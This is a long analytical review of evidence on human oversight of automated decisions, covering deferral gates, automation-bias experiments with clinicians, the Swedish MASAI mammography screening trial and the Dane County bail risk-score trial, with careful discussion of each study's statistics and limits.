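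The paper's main finding is this absence of "silent errors", but eleven cases are weak evidence for it. A gate that held back seven of the eleven cases at random would have caught both errors almost four times in ten. If the system were wrong in half the cases it let through, it would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen. Seck chose the cases from a set of 26 to expose the failures that the system was designed to prevent, and also supplied the answer key.

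The comparison of silent errors is also unfair. The simpler methods had no gate, so all their mistakes were silent. A random gate that sent seven of their eleven cases to a human would have flagged, on average, about four of the six errors made by the better of the two simpler methods. A useful comparison would give every method the same number of reviews.

In the study, the simpler methods tended to grant appeals that should have failed, in one case even though a long written analysis had correctly found that the patient did not meet the criteria. This pattern is worth testing on a larger scale. A reviewer who read the analysis could have spotted the contradiction, and perhaps a gate that compared the reasoning with the verdict could have too. A gate that checked only the final confidence figure might well have missed it.

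### A simulation in which the answer is built in

Simulations use invented cases instead of recorded ones. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, ran 200 rounds of 10,000 synthetic decisions and compared two gates for choosing which ones to automate. The first gate automated the cases in which the model was most confident. The second gate's criteria also included how serious the consequences would be and how good the legal or policy source behind the decision was. Both gates automated 44.47% of cases, but the error rate among automated decisions was 12.29% with the first and 8.78% with the second.

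The equal coverage is a strength of the design, since a gate can always reduce errors by automating less. The result nevertheless follows largely from one formula, which gives the probability that a decision is right:

```
z = -2.2 + 2.6 × model confidence + 1.9 × authority of the source
    + 0.9 if the source is from the right jurisdiction
    - 1.4 if the sources conflict

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
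```

The simulation draws its errors from this probability. The fuller gate requires the same probability to be at least 0.75 and also uses the authority, jurisdiction and conflict values directly. The simple gate uses only the model's confidence. Four cases with identical confidence show what the simple gate misses.

| Model confidence 0.80 and... | Chance of error | Simple gate | Fuller gate |
|---|---|---|---|
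| good source (0.78), right jurisdiction, no conflict | 9% | treats all four alike | can automate |
| weak source (0.25) | 22% | | refers |
| good source, wrong jurisdiction | 20% | | refers |
| good source, conflict with another | 30% | | refers |

A gate that uses each case's true chance of error will outperform one that uses only one of the factors that determine it. If Sarker had made errors depend only on the model's confidence, no other gate with equal coverage could have had a lower expected error rate than the simple gate. The simulation therefore shows that the extra information helps if it predicts errors and the office can measure it without mistakes. Neither condition is certain when somebody has to judge how authoritative a source is.

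Other results follow even more directly from the assumptions. Automated decisions with an inadequate source fell from about 207 per 1,000 to zero because, as Sarker points out, the fuller gate blocks all of them. Serious automated errors fell by 79%, and this gate prevents the cases with the gravest consequences from being automated. Sarker presents the exercise as a check that the rules behave as intended, not as evidence about real organisations, and says that it leaves out what human reviewers do.

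That omission affects the headline figure. In a round of 10,000 decisions, each gate automates about 4,447. The simple gate lets through about 547 errors and the fuller one 390. The fuller gate sends the other 156 or so to the review queue, in place of the same number of cases that the model got right. If reviewers see the model's verdict and accept half of the wrong ones, they correct only about 78 of those 156 errors. If they decide without seeing it, and are equally accurate on both queues, the full reduction of about 156 errors remains.

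### What a replay takes for granted

The replay of the benefits office has the same weak point. It takes the caseworkers' 144 errors on the deferred files from decisions they made without the model, on a normal mix of work. Once the gate is in use, they see only the files the model found difficult, and they probably see its verdict too. If that verdict sways them as in the earlier example, they make 324 errors on these files, which brings the total to 724 and shrinks the saving compared with caseworkers alone from 256 errors to 76. But reviewers might also do better than they did on the old files. A team that used to handle 10,000 applications and now gets 1,800 could spend more than five times as long on each, if the team stays the same size. A replay cannot show which of these will happen, because its reviewers made their decisions without the system. An experiment in the next section tests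 the assumption directly.

Gaps in the records also cause errors. A bank that tests a gate only on the loans it made learns nothing about how the gate would work for the applicants it refused, who may include the people for whom the new model is least reliable.

Some organisations follow a replay with a shadow run, in which the system processes new cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its output. This can show that the model is less accurate on new cases than on the recorded ones, or that its confidence scores no longer match its actual accuracy. Reviewers do not see the output during a shadow run, so the run cannot test how they would respond to it.

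## Experiments with human reviewers

Experiments can measure how reviewers respond to a system's output, because the researchers know the correct answers and control what each reviewer sees. Most participants in the experiments below were clinicians who judged written or recorded cases, with no patient waiting for the result. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a system's output changes decisions than of how often reviewers make mistakes at work.

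### Accepting wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many reviewers accept them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

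| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made with correct and wrong suggestions but does not include ratings made without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

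The same difficulty affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

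That average covers all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after AI training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had it, or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because every group had access to ChatGPT.

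Some evidence from working clinics seems to point the other way, but it does not rule out automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed. To detect automation bias, the researchers would have had to look separately at the patients the chatbot was wrong about.

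### Withholding the prediction

A system that defers its least reliable cases to a reviewer can also hide its verdict on them, so that the reviewer isn't misled by wrong advice. The replay of the benefits office assumed that reviewers would then decide as they had before the system existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

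Each clinician read the files of nine patients who had been in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every file required three decisions. The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see some scores replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The second group had to confirm, before continuing, that when the model deferred on a cause, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had it.

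The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients in the study, they selected 28, about nine tenths of which were wrong. No real gate has the answers, but this design separates the clinicians' reaction to a deferral from the quality of the gate. The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with notice |
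|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |

A replay would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31% of necessary treatments, their rate without AI. They actually missed 42%, about as many as when they saw the mostly wrong scores. Withholding the scores prevented the additional unnecessary treatments but not the additional missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

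The evidence for this effect is weaker than it appears from the table. The seven-point gap in treatment accuracy between no AI and the deferral notice is not statistically significant, although the increase in missed treatments is. Before collecting data, the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and it recovered almost completely with the notice. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with the notice, but that difference is not significant either. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected comparisons with those cases. The comparison between showing and withholding scores does not have this problem, because each clinician was randomly assigned to one version.

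Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the question they had answered. Or they may have focused on the scores that remained visible and paid less attention to the missing one. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, a clinician may treat only the heart failure. A benefits system that checks income, rent and household size separately could have the same effect if it withheld only its verdict on income.

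Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work missed 43% of treatments after a deferral and 30% without AI. For those who had used one, the figures were 37% and 35%. The smaller gap might mean that people learn to interpret a deferral, but the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be physicians. The researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

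*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's guess was right for half. The researchers varied whether a message told participants about the deferral and whether it revealed the model's guess. The two figures marked "about" follow from the averages the researchers report.

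| Accuracy | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had guessed. Bondi and colleagues think this notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but they did not test this. Showing the guess did more harm than good. When participants were not told about the deferral, seeing a correct guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

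The researchers attribute this imbalance to the overlap between human and machine errors. Without seeing the model's guess, participants agreed with it on 69.6% of the photographs it classified correctly, but on only 44.9% of those it got wrong. Fewer participants could therefore switch to the model's answer when it was correct. The same could happen in any office where the model and the reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same files.

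Both experiments support hiding the model's verdict on cases it defers. Their results conflict on the deferral notice, perhaps because the tasks differed. Participants gave one answer per photograph, so a deferral left the whole decision to them. Clinicians gave three answers per patient and still saw the model's other scores after a deferral. The comparisons also differ, because Bondi and colleagues' experiment had no true equivalent of working without AI. Even when its participants saw no message, they had already learned that an AI system was deferring photographs. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or reviewers with different levels of expertise.

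The figures also suggest that human accuracy can fall sharply on deferred cases. In the project's historical records, individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of photographs correctly, whereas participants in the experiment labelled 58.4% of the deferred photographs correctly. The participants were different people, but most of the drop probably reflects how difficult the deferred photographs were.

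### Judging first

Reviewers who must sign off on a verdict have to see it, but they can be required to record their own judgement first. Psychologists call techniques of this kind cognitive forcing. The hope is that reviewers who have already examined the evidence will use the system's output to reconsider their judgement, not to replace it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 48 participants in Germany. Of these, 37.5% were final-year medical students and 39.6% were doctors still in training, though the paper describes the participants as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and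 could revise their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. This is close to the half that the invented reviewers caught when they could see the model's verdict, so those reviewers were not unusually careless.

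Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw the recommendation first, although the researchers had predicted they would be. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. That gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy. The unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so many participants must have heard the sound correctly and then changed their answer to match the AI's.

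After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable. Participants' confidence in their own classifications and their trust in the AI both fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale. Low trust would not necessarily have protected them from wrong advice. Bondi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human, but wrong advice still reduced clinicians' accuracy.

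Some of this deference is reasonable for a person who believes the stated accuracy. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of recordings correctly, believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI would be right and the physician wrong in 19.2% of all cases (0.96 × 0.20), and the reverse would happen in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). The AI would therefore be right in 86% of disagreements, so the physician should usually defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% without anyone noticing, the physician still defers, despite being right in 80% of disagreements.

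A physician who does not learn the correct answers has little chance of discovering that an AI is malfunctioning, but an organisation that checks a sample has a much better chance. If an AI is really 96% accurate, the probability of four or more errors in ten randomly chosen cases is less than one in 2,000. Fully checking ten cases from the second block would therefore have revealed a problem that most participants had not noticed by the end of the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

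Another limit of the experiment is that the blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, although the stable unaided answers make that less likely. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. A real system might fail more gradually or only for some patients, which would be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues add that requiring an independent judgement might help reviewers keep their diagnostic skills, even if it does not improve their immediate decisions.

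### Showing how far to trust the output

If reviewers defer to the system because they overestimate it, more accurate information about its reliability should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in the 2025 trial, the physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot, in this case ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the chatbot's recommendations contained deliberate errors. These were available to every physician, and the researchers varied only the information that came with the recommendations.

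The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, with a traffic light. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each state their confidence in the recommendation. The average would set the colour:

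```
red:     average below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests
orange:  average above that accuracy but below 100%
green:   average of 100%
```

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. If the three models' confidence ratings are 95%, 80% and 60%, the average is 78%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, but the light is orange because all three ratings must be 100% for it to turn green. The standard safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green.

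Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in. The cues probably helped, but the true benefit could be anything from trivial to substantial.

The trial cannot show which cue was responsible, because no physician saw one without the other. The overall accuracy figure might have made physicians more sceptical about every recommendation, or the light might have helped them identify the wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the light. Even then, the cues would not be fully independent, since the accuracy figure also determines the boundary between red and orange.

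The answer matters to an organisation that wants to copy the method, because displaying an accuracy figure takes almost no extra work, while the light requires three additional model outputs for every case. The light also depends on how well the models recognise errors. GPT-5.1 generated the advice and was also one of the three models that judged it. The researchers had planted the errors, and a model may recognise planted errors more easily than its own. In ordinary use, some wrong recommendations would get an orange or green light, and a reviewer who had learned to rely on the light might check those less carefully than before.

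Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, find that people can learn from experience what an AI's stated confidence means and correct for its errors. The two main quantities in their model of this learning are baseline trust, which is how much a person relies on the AI in general, and confidence sensitivity, which is how much that reliance changes with the stated confidence. Both change after each case, and some errors change them more than others. A reviewer who trusts an overconfident system too much at every confidence level needs a different correction from one who ignores the difference between 60% and 95%.

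Reviewers can learn in this way only if they find out what the right answer was. In a benefits office, a reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag may never hear about it unless the applicant appeals. The office could therefore also use its sample of fully checked applications to tell reviewers which of their decisions were wrong and what the model's stated confidence had been.

### Unequal use of the same score

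People may also use a score differently for different groups. Bondi and colleagues summarise an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which participants used a risk score to help them make predictions about loan applicants and about defendants awaiting trial. The participants made biased judgements and did not properly account for how well the model performed, however the researchers presented the predicted risk. In another experiment published that year, Green and Chen found that using a risk score led participants to predict higher risks for black defendants and lower risks for white defendants. They recruited members of the public online, so the size of the effect among judges could be quite different.

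A test of the model would miss this. Suppose a reviewer would estimate 0.30 for each of two applicants without seeing the model's score, which is 0.40 for both. After seeing the score, the reviewer raises the estimate to 0.38 for the applicant from group B, but only to 0.32 for the applicant from group A. If the office refuses applications above 0.35, it refuses only the applicant from group B. Because the model's scores are identical, the office can find the difference only by comparing reviewers' final decisions for people with similar scores.

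### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging human oversight. It succeeds under the first if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and under the second if they do no worse than the human alone. The experiments show that a pair can easily meet one standard and fail the other.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI? | At least as good as the human? |
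|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, mostly wrong predictions | 62% | 10% | 50% | yes | no |
| Respiratory failure, mostly right predictions | 76% | 91% | 81% | no | yes |
| Heart sounds, last block | above 58% | 0% | 58% | yes | no |
| Written cases with a chatbot | 74% | about 90% | 76% | no | yes |

The last row comes from a trial with 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to the chatbot had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*,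 a later trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance in patient-care tasks.

In every row, the pair's accuracy lies between that of the human and that of the AI. The reviewer corrects some of the AI's errors but also ignores some of its correct advice, or abandons some correct judgements of their own, so the pair does better than the worse partner but not the better one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed many experiments of this kind in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, the combination also did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat the better partner when that was the human and to fall short of it when that was the AI. An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, similarly concludes that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.

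*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a report on an article by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), instead recommends asking whether a human and an AI together perform better than human reasoning alone. This comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a new AI tool. An organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to an existing automated system needs to compare the pair with the AI alone. A benefits office that replaces caseworkers with a model and a smaller team of reviewers should make both comparisons, because it could have kept the caseworkers or used the model without reviewers.

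The comparison also has to cover the whole mix of cases. The two rows on respiratory failure separate predictions that were mostly right from those that were mostly wrong, which nobody can do in advance. Weighting the rows by their 107 and 28 predictions gives rough overall accuracies of 73% for clinicians alone, 74% for the model alone and 75% for clinicians who saw every prediction. With the 28 predictions withheld from clinicians, the figure is about 77%. The pair therefore meets both standards, but by margins so small that chance could explain them. If the model had decided the 107 cases alone and clinicians only the other 28, accuracy would have been about 84%. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because it depends on a gate set with most of the answers already known.

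Whether reviewers improve accuracy also depends on how often the system fails. Suppose an AI works at 90% accuracy for eleven months of the year and then gets every case wrong for a month. If reviewers perform as they did in the heart-sound experiment, the AI alone is right in 82.5% of cases over the year, and the AI and reviewer together in 79.5%. The pair is more accurate over the year only if the failure lasts more than about a month and a half. In the bad month, however, more than half of patients would get the right result with reviewers, and none would without them. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy might miss this benefit and conclude that it is better off without reviewers. If it could detect the failure within a few days, it would need reviewers much less for this purpose.

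## Field trials and records of systems in use

A field trial puts a system into ordinary work for a randomly chosen share of cases and leaves the rest unchanged. Its results, unlike those of the experiments above, therefore reflect the effects of queues, habits and shortcuts in a real workplace. The largest such trial in cancer screening took place in Sweden.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

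Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested an arrangement with fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this arrangement or the usual one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Two radiologists also read the mammograms that the program failed to score, which were fewer than 1% of cases.

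The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the image before switching on the marks. They were to recall women with scores in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
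| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no change in false alarms.

The last row is the trial's main outcome, and *The Lancet* published the results in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so a method that saved work by missing dangerous tumours would probably lead to more of them.

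Lång, Josefsson and colleagues also decided in advance when they might stop their trial. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reports a safety check after the first 80,000 women. The usual detection rate was about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the trial could have ended early if the rate in the AI group had dropped to 3, but it was 6.1. Throughout the trial they monitored the recall rate, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

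### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work. The researchers had to set the acceptable margin in advance, and they chose 20% more interval cancers. At the control group's rate, that is about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

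The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed because the whole interval lies below 1.20, but the interval would have had to lie below 1.00 to show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 82 and 93 cancers would appear about four times in ten.

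Several reports nevertheless treat the 12% difference as proven. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* both present the reduction as fact in their headlines. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, from the trial team's own Lund University, lists the 12% among the benefits, along with 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes. These figures are correct for the women in the trial, but they do not establish what would happen to other women. A second ASCO Post article, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

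The evidence for an improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, is better. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds tumours that would never have caused illness. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should put roughly the same number of cancers in each group, many of the extra 76 were probably tumours that standard reading would have found in a later round or never.

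Finding a tumour one screening round earlier may save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. The types of tumour found are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest grade of cancer confined to the milk ducts did not increase. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

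### Routing, scores and marks

The AI group differed from the control group in three ways. Most mammograms had one reader instead of two, the readers knew the risk score, and the program marked suspicious areas on some images. The trial introduced these changes together, so it cannot separate the effect of routing mammograms to one or two readers from the effect of the marks. A hospital that adopted only the routing might reduce its reading workload without finding more cancers.

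The interim figures from Lång and colleagues contain a clue.

| Score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Mammograms with a score of 10 had two readers, as in the control group, so any additional detection among them came from the scores, the marks or the separate worklist. As 85% of the AI group's cancers were in this row, the information on the screen probably explains most of the gain in detection, and the routing explains the reduction in readings. This is an inference, because the program never scored the control group's mammograms, so nobody can compare the two groups row by row. A direct test would need two more groups, one in which the score set the number of readers but stayed hidden, and one in which two readers saw the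 marks on suspicious images.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting a high score to make them more alert and a low one to make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman. They tried to use the machine's influence on radiologists, whereas the clinicians' experiment on respiratory failure was designed to reduce such influence by withholding predictions.

The radiologists often overrode the program. By the interim check, they had recalled 189 of the 490 women it had placed in the top 1%, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added as many as 301 false alarms to the 617 in the whole AI group. The radiologists may have missed tumours in some of the 301, but the false alarm rate could hardly have stayed level without these overrides.

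Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI increased cancer detection by only 4% to 5% compared with double reading. They suggest that the larger gain in MASAI could come from different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the program acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists did not see its results. Mammograms that the program scored highly went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected them. This design protects the first readers from automation bias, but it also means the program cannot help them notice cancers as they read.

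The routing also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions on old mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave about 45% of interval cancers that score. Updating the software therefore changes which women get a second reader, so a clinic that updates should check the new scores before relying on the trial's results.

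### Why radiologists still read every image

At the interim check, a radiologist had to read about 5,100 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. Leaving these mammograms to the program would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening. MASAI did not test this, because at least one human read every image. The six include only cancers that radiologists found while knowing that the program had rated the images low-risk.

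Lång and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the decision to recall with radiologists. Doing so keeps false alarms down and meets existing medical and legal requirements, while the position of AI as the only reader is uncertain. Gommers, the first author of the final report, says that the study does not support replacing health-care professionals.

AI works alone in some other kinds of screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system looked for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, and both figures met targets set in advance. A breast screening programme that cleared 90.7% of healthy women would recall the other 9.3%, about six times the proportion in MASAI. Whether a system can act alone therefore depends on how common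 the disease is and the consequences of a false alarm, as well as on the model.

The trial's setting also matters, because sixteen radiologists at one unit read all the mammograms, and nearly all had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. Many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the method, according to Lund University. Those regions' interval cancer rates over the next few years will show whether radiologists who know the AI's reputation read as carefully as those who tested it in the trial.

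### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

MASAI's researchers could use tissue samples and the cancer registry to find out who had cancer. But keeping a defendant in jail or refusing a loan can prevent researchers from checking whether the decision was right, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done after release or whether the applicant would have repaid.

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) between 2017 and 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the PSA estimates the risks that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise. Officials saw the PSA in about half of the cases,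 chosen effectively at random, and could ignore it. The paper calls these officials judges, but Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says they were court commissioners.

The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), uses the trial's interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. The following percentages come from their counts.

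| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differs from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing officials the PSA moved their decisions slightly towards its recommendations. It changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many did. In the table, officials agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing it and in three quarters of cases when they saw it. An organisation that logged only the second figure might be misled into concluding that its officials deferred to the tool.

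Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if it imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well after release without it, or releases someone who then misbehaves. They cannot count the first kind of error directly, but random assignment lets them calculate how its frequency changes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and officials release 740 in each. Without the PSA, 590 of those released behave well and 150 misbehave. With it, 600 behave well and 140 misbehave. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if officials release 10 more of them with the PSA, they must have imposed bail on 10 fewer. They also release 10 fewer people who misbehave. The PSA has then prevented 20 wrong decisions, although the total remains unknown.

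In the real data, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the error rate for any of the three risks, and officials did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to override. Interviews in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) suggest one reason, which is that judges who already read the criminal record gain little from a score that summarises it. Judges who thought aloud while using the PSA looked first at the charge and the defendant's particular history, and one "pretty much disregarded the risk scores".

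By the researchers' measure, following the PSA automatically would have been worse. It would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often and had a significantly higher overall error rate for violent crime. This is largely because the tool is strict. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime. If that rate would still be 5% with everyone released, at least 31% of the tool's decisions would be errors. Officials imposed bail in about 25% of cases, so their error rate could not exceed 30% even if they released every person who went on to commit a violent crime. This comparison weights both kinds of error equally. A county that considers a violent crime far worse than an unnecessary bail payment might reach a different conclusion.

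A trial can also change the behaviour it measures. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how much the measured effect would shift if judges responded to the score in different ways. For example, a judge who sees the PSA in every second case might learn which facts it emphasises and apply them in the other cases too. The trial would then underestimate the PSA's influence.

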